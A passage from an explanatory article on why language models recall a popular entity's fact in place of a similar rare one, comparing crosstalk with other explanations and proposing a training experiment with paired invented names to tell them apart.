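The wording of the prompt mattered more. For 18 to 45 questions per model, Ruscio and Thompson found one format that worked and another that failed. They copied the internal state from the successful prompt into the failing one, three quarters of the way through the network. This restored the first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the state came from a different question. With the successful format, the model had evidently retrieved something specific to the fact. This is consistent with crosstalk, but also with a model that responded to the cue in one format but not in the other.

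### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ more clearly in some predictions than in others:

| Explanation | More similar entities | Higher popularity ratio | Wider model | Reworded question | Right answer inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosstalk | More errors, with answers from the similar entity | More errors | Fewer errors, especially between unrelated entities | May restore the right answer | Present but outscored |
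| Fact never learned | May affect the guess | Popular answers become likelier guesses | Fewer errors if memory was short | Right only by luck | Absent |
| Ambiguous name | Matters if the names are easily confused | More errors when cues are weak | No direct effect | Helps only if it adds a better cue | Present for the less likely reading |
| General rule | Matters if both fit the rule | More errors as examples of the rule increase | Could help or hurt | Same default for unfamiliar names | Exception weak or absent |
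| Neglected cue | More errors if fewer words differ | More errors | No clear prediction | Helps if the cue becomes more prominent | Appears once the model uses the cue |

The popularity ratio is the most thoroughly tested of these factors, but it is the least useful for telling the explanations apart, because all the explanations are consistent with models giving the popular answer more often as the ratio rises. The 2025 training experiments held the number of rare statements constant, so a simple lack of exposure is an unlikely explanation, but the others remain possible.

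Researchers have tested the effect of similarity mainly by training models on new facts. Kaplan and colleagues' results favour crosstalk, but in Zhang and colleagues' updating experiments, errors clearly increased only for names that were almost identical. There appear to be no tests of ordinary recall that both measure how similar the keys are and check which entity the wrong answer came from.

Almost no studies test the effect of width, because most compare models by total size. Smith and colleagues say that their data on scholarly references are consistent with a signal-to-noise account but don't rule out others. They cite a measurement showing that parameter count grows as width to the power of 2.52. By that measure, a model with ten times as many parameters is only about 2.5 times as wide, which reduces the typical overlap between random keys by 37%. The larger model also has more layers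 and more room for facts, so an improvement with size can't be attributed specifically to reduced overlap. Larger models can even do worse on invented concepts. Llama 3 70B explained the meaning of 51% of *PhantomBench*'s invented terms, compared with 26% for the 8B model.

The October 2026 study and the experiments on internal states tested rewording and traces of the right answer on general trivia questions, not specifically on cases where a popular entity had replaced a similar, less popular one. Success with contrastive decoding doesn't prove interference either, because the method can also work when a model stored only part of the fact.

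### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would vary repetition, similarity and model width separately, confirm that the model stored the rare fact, and then remove the popular fact's contribution during recall. Researchers could train models from scratch on biographies of invented people, paired by similar names such as Holt and Hult. Consistent spelling and unique full names would rule out ambiguity about who was meant. If each person also had a unique birthplace, researchers could trace a wrong answer to its source, and the model could not rely on a general rule, such as where bakers usually come from.

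The rare fact could appear 20 times in every dataset, and the popular one 20, 200 or 2,000 times, with unrelated text keeping the total length constant. Only some pairs would have similar names and occupations, and the researchers would check how similar the keys are inside the trained models. They would also need to train models of several widths, first with the same depth, so that wider models have more parameters, and then with the same number of parameters, so that wider models have fewer layers. Comparing the two sets would help separate the effect of width from the effects of size and depth.

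To confirm that the model stored Hult's birthplace, the researchers could use Calderon and colleagues' method. They would give the model her biography, stopping just before her birthplace, and give the same text to a second model trained on the same data without that fact. If the first model completed the text with "Oslo" 80% of the time and the second did so 1% of the time, the first must have learned the fact.

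The researchers would then ask the short question about Hult's birthplace and select the cases where the first model answered "Lisbon". In each case, they would suppress the activity that carries Holt's facts and ask again. They would have to suppress it during the lookup, because Ruscio and Thompson's results show that changing one rival's final score can reveal little. They would also repeat the test on the twin and, for comparison, suppress the facts of an equally popular but unrelated person.

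If the model had been guessing, it would probably switch to another wrong city. If it had neglected the cue, suppressing Holt's facts alone would not bring back Oslo, but strengthening the signal from the name "Hult" might. Under crosstalk, Oslo should return when the researchers suppress Holt's facts, and the pairs with the most similar keys should have produced the most errors before the suppression. If Oslo returned in 60 of 100 such cases, but in only five when the researchers suppressed the unrelated person's facts and hardly ever in the twin, interference from Holt's fact would be the best explanation for most of the errors.
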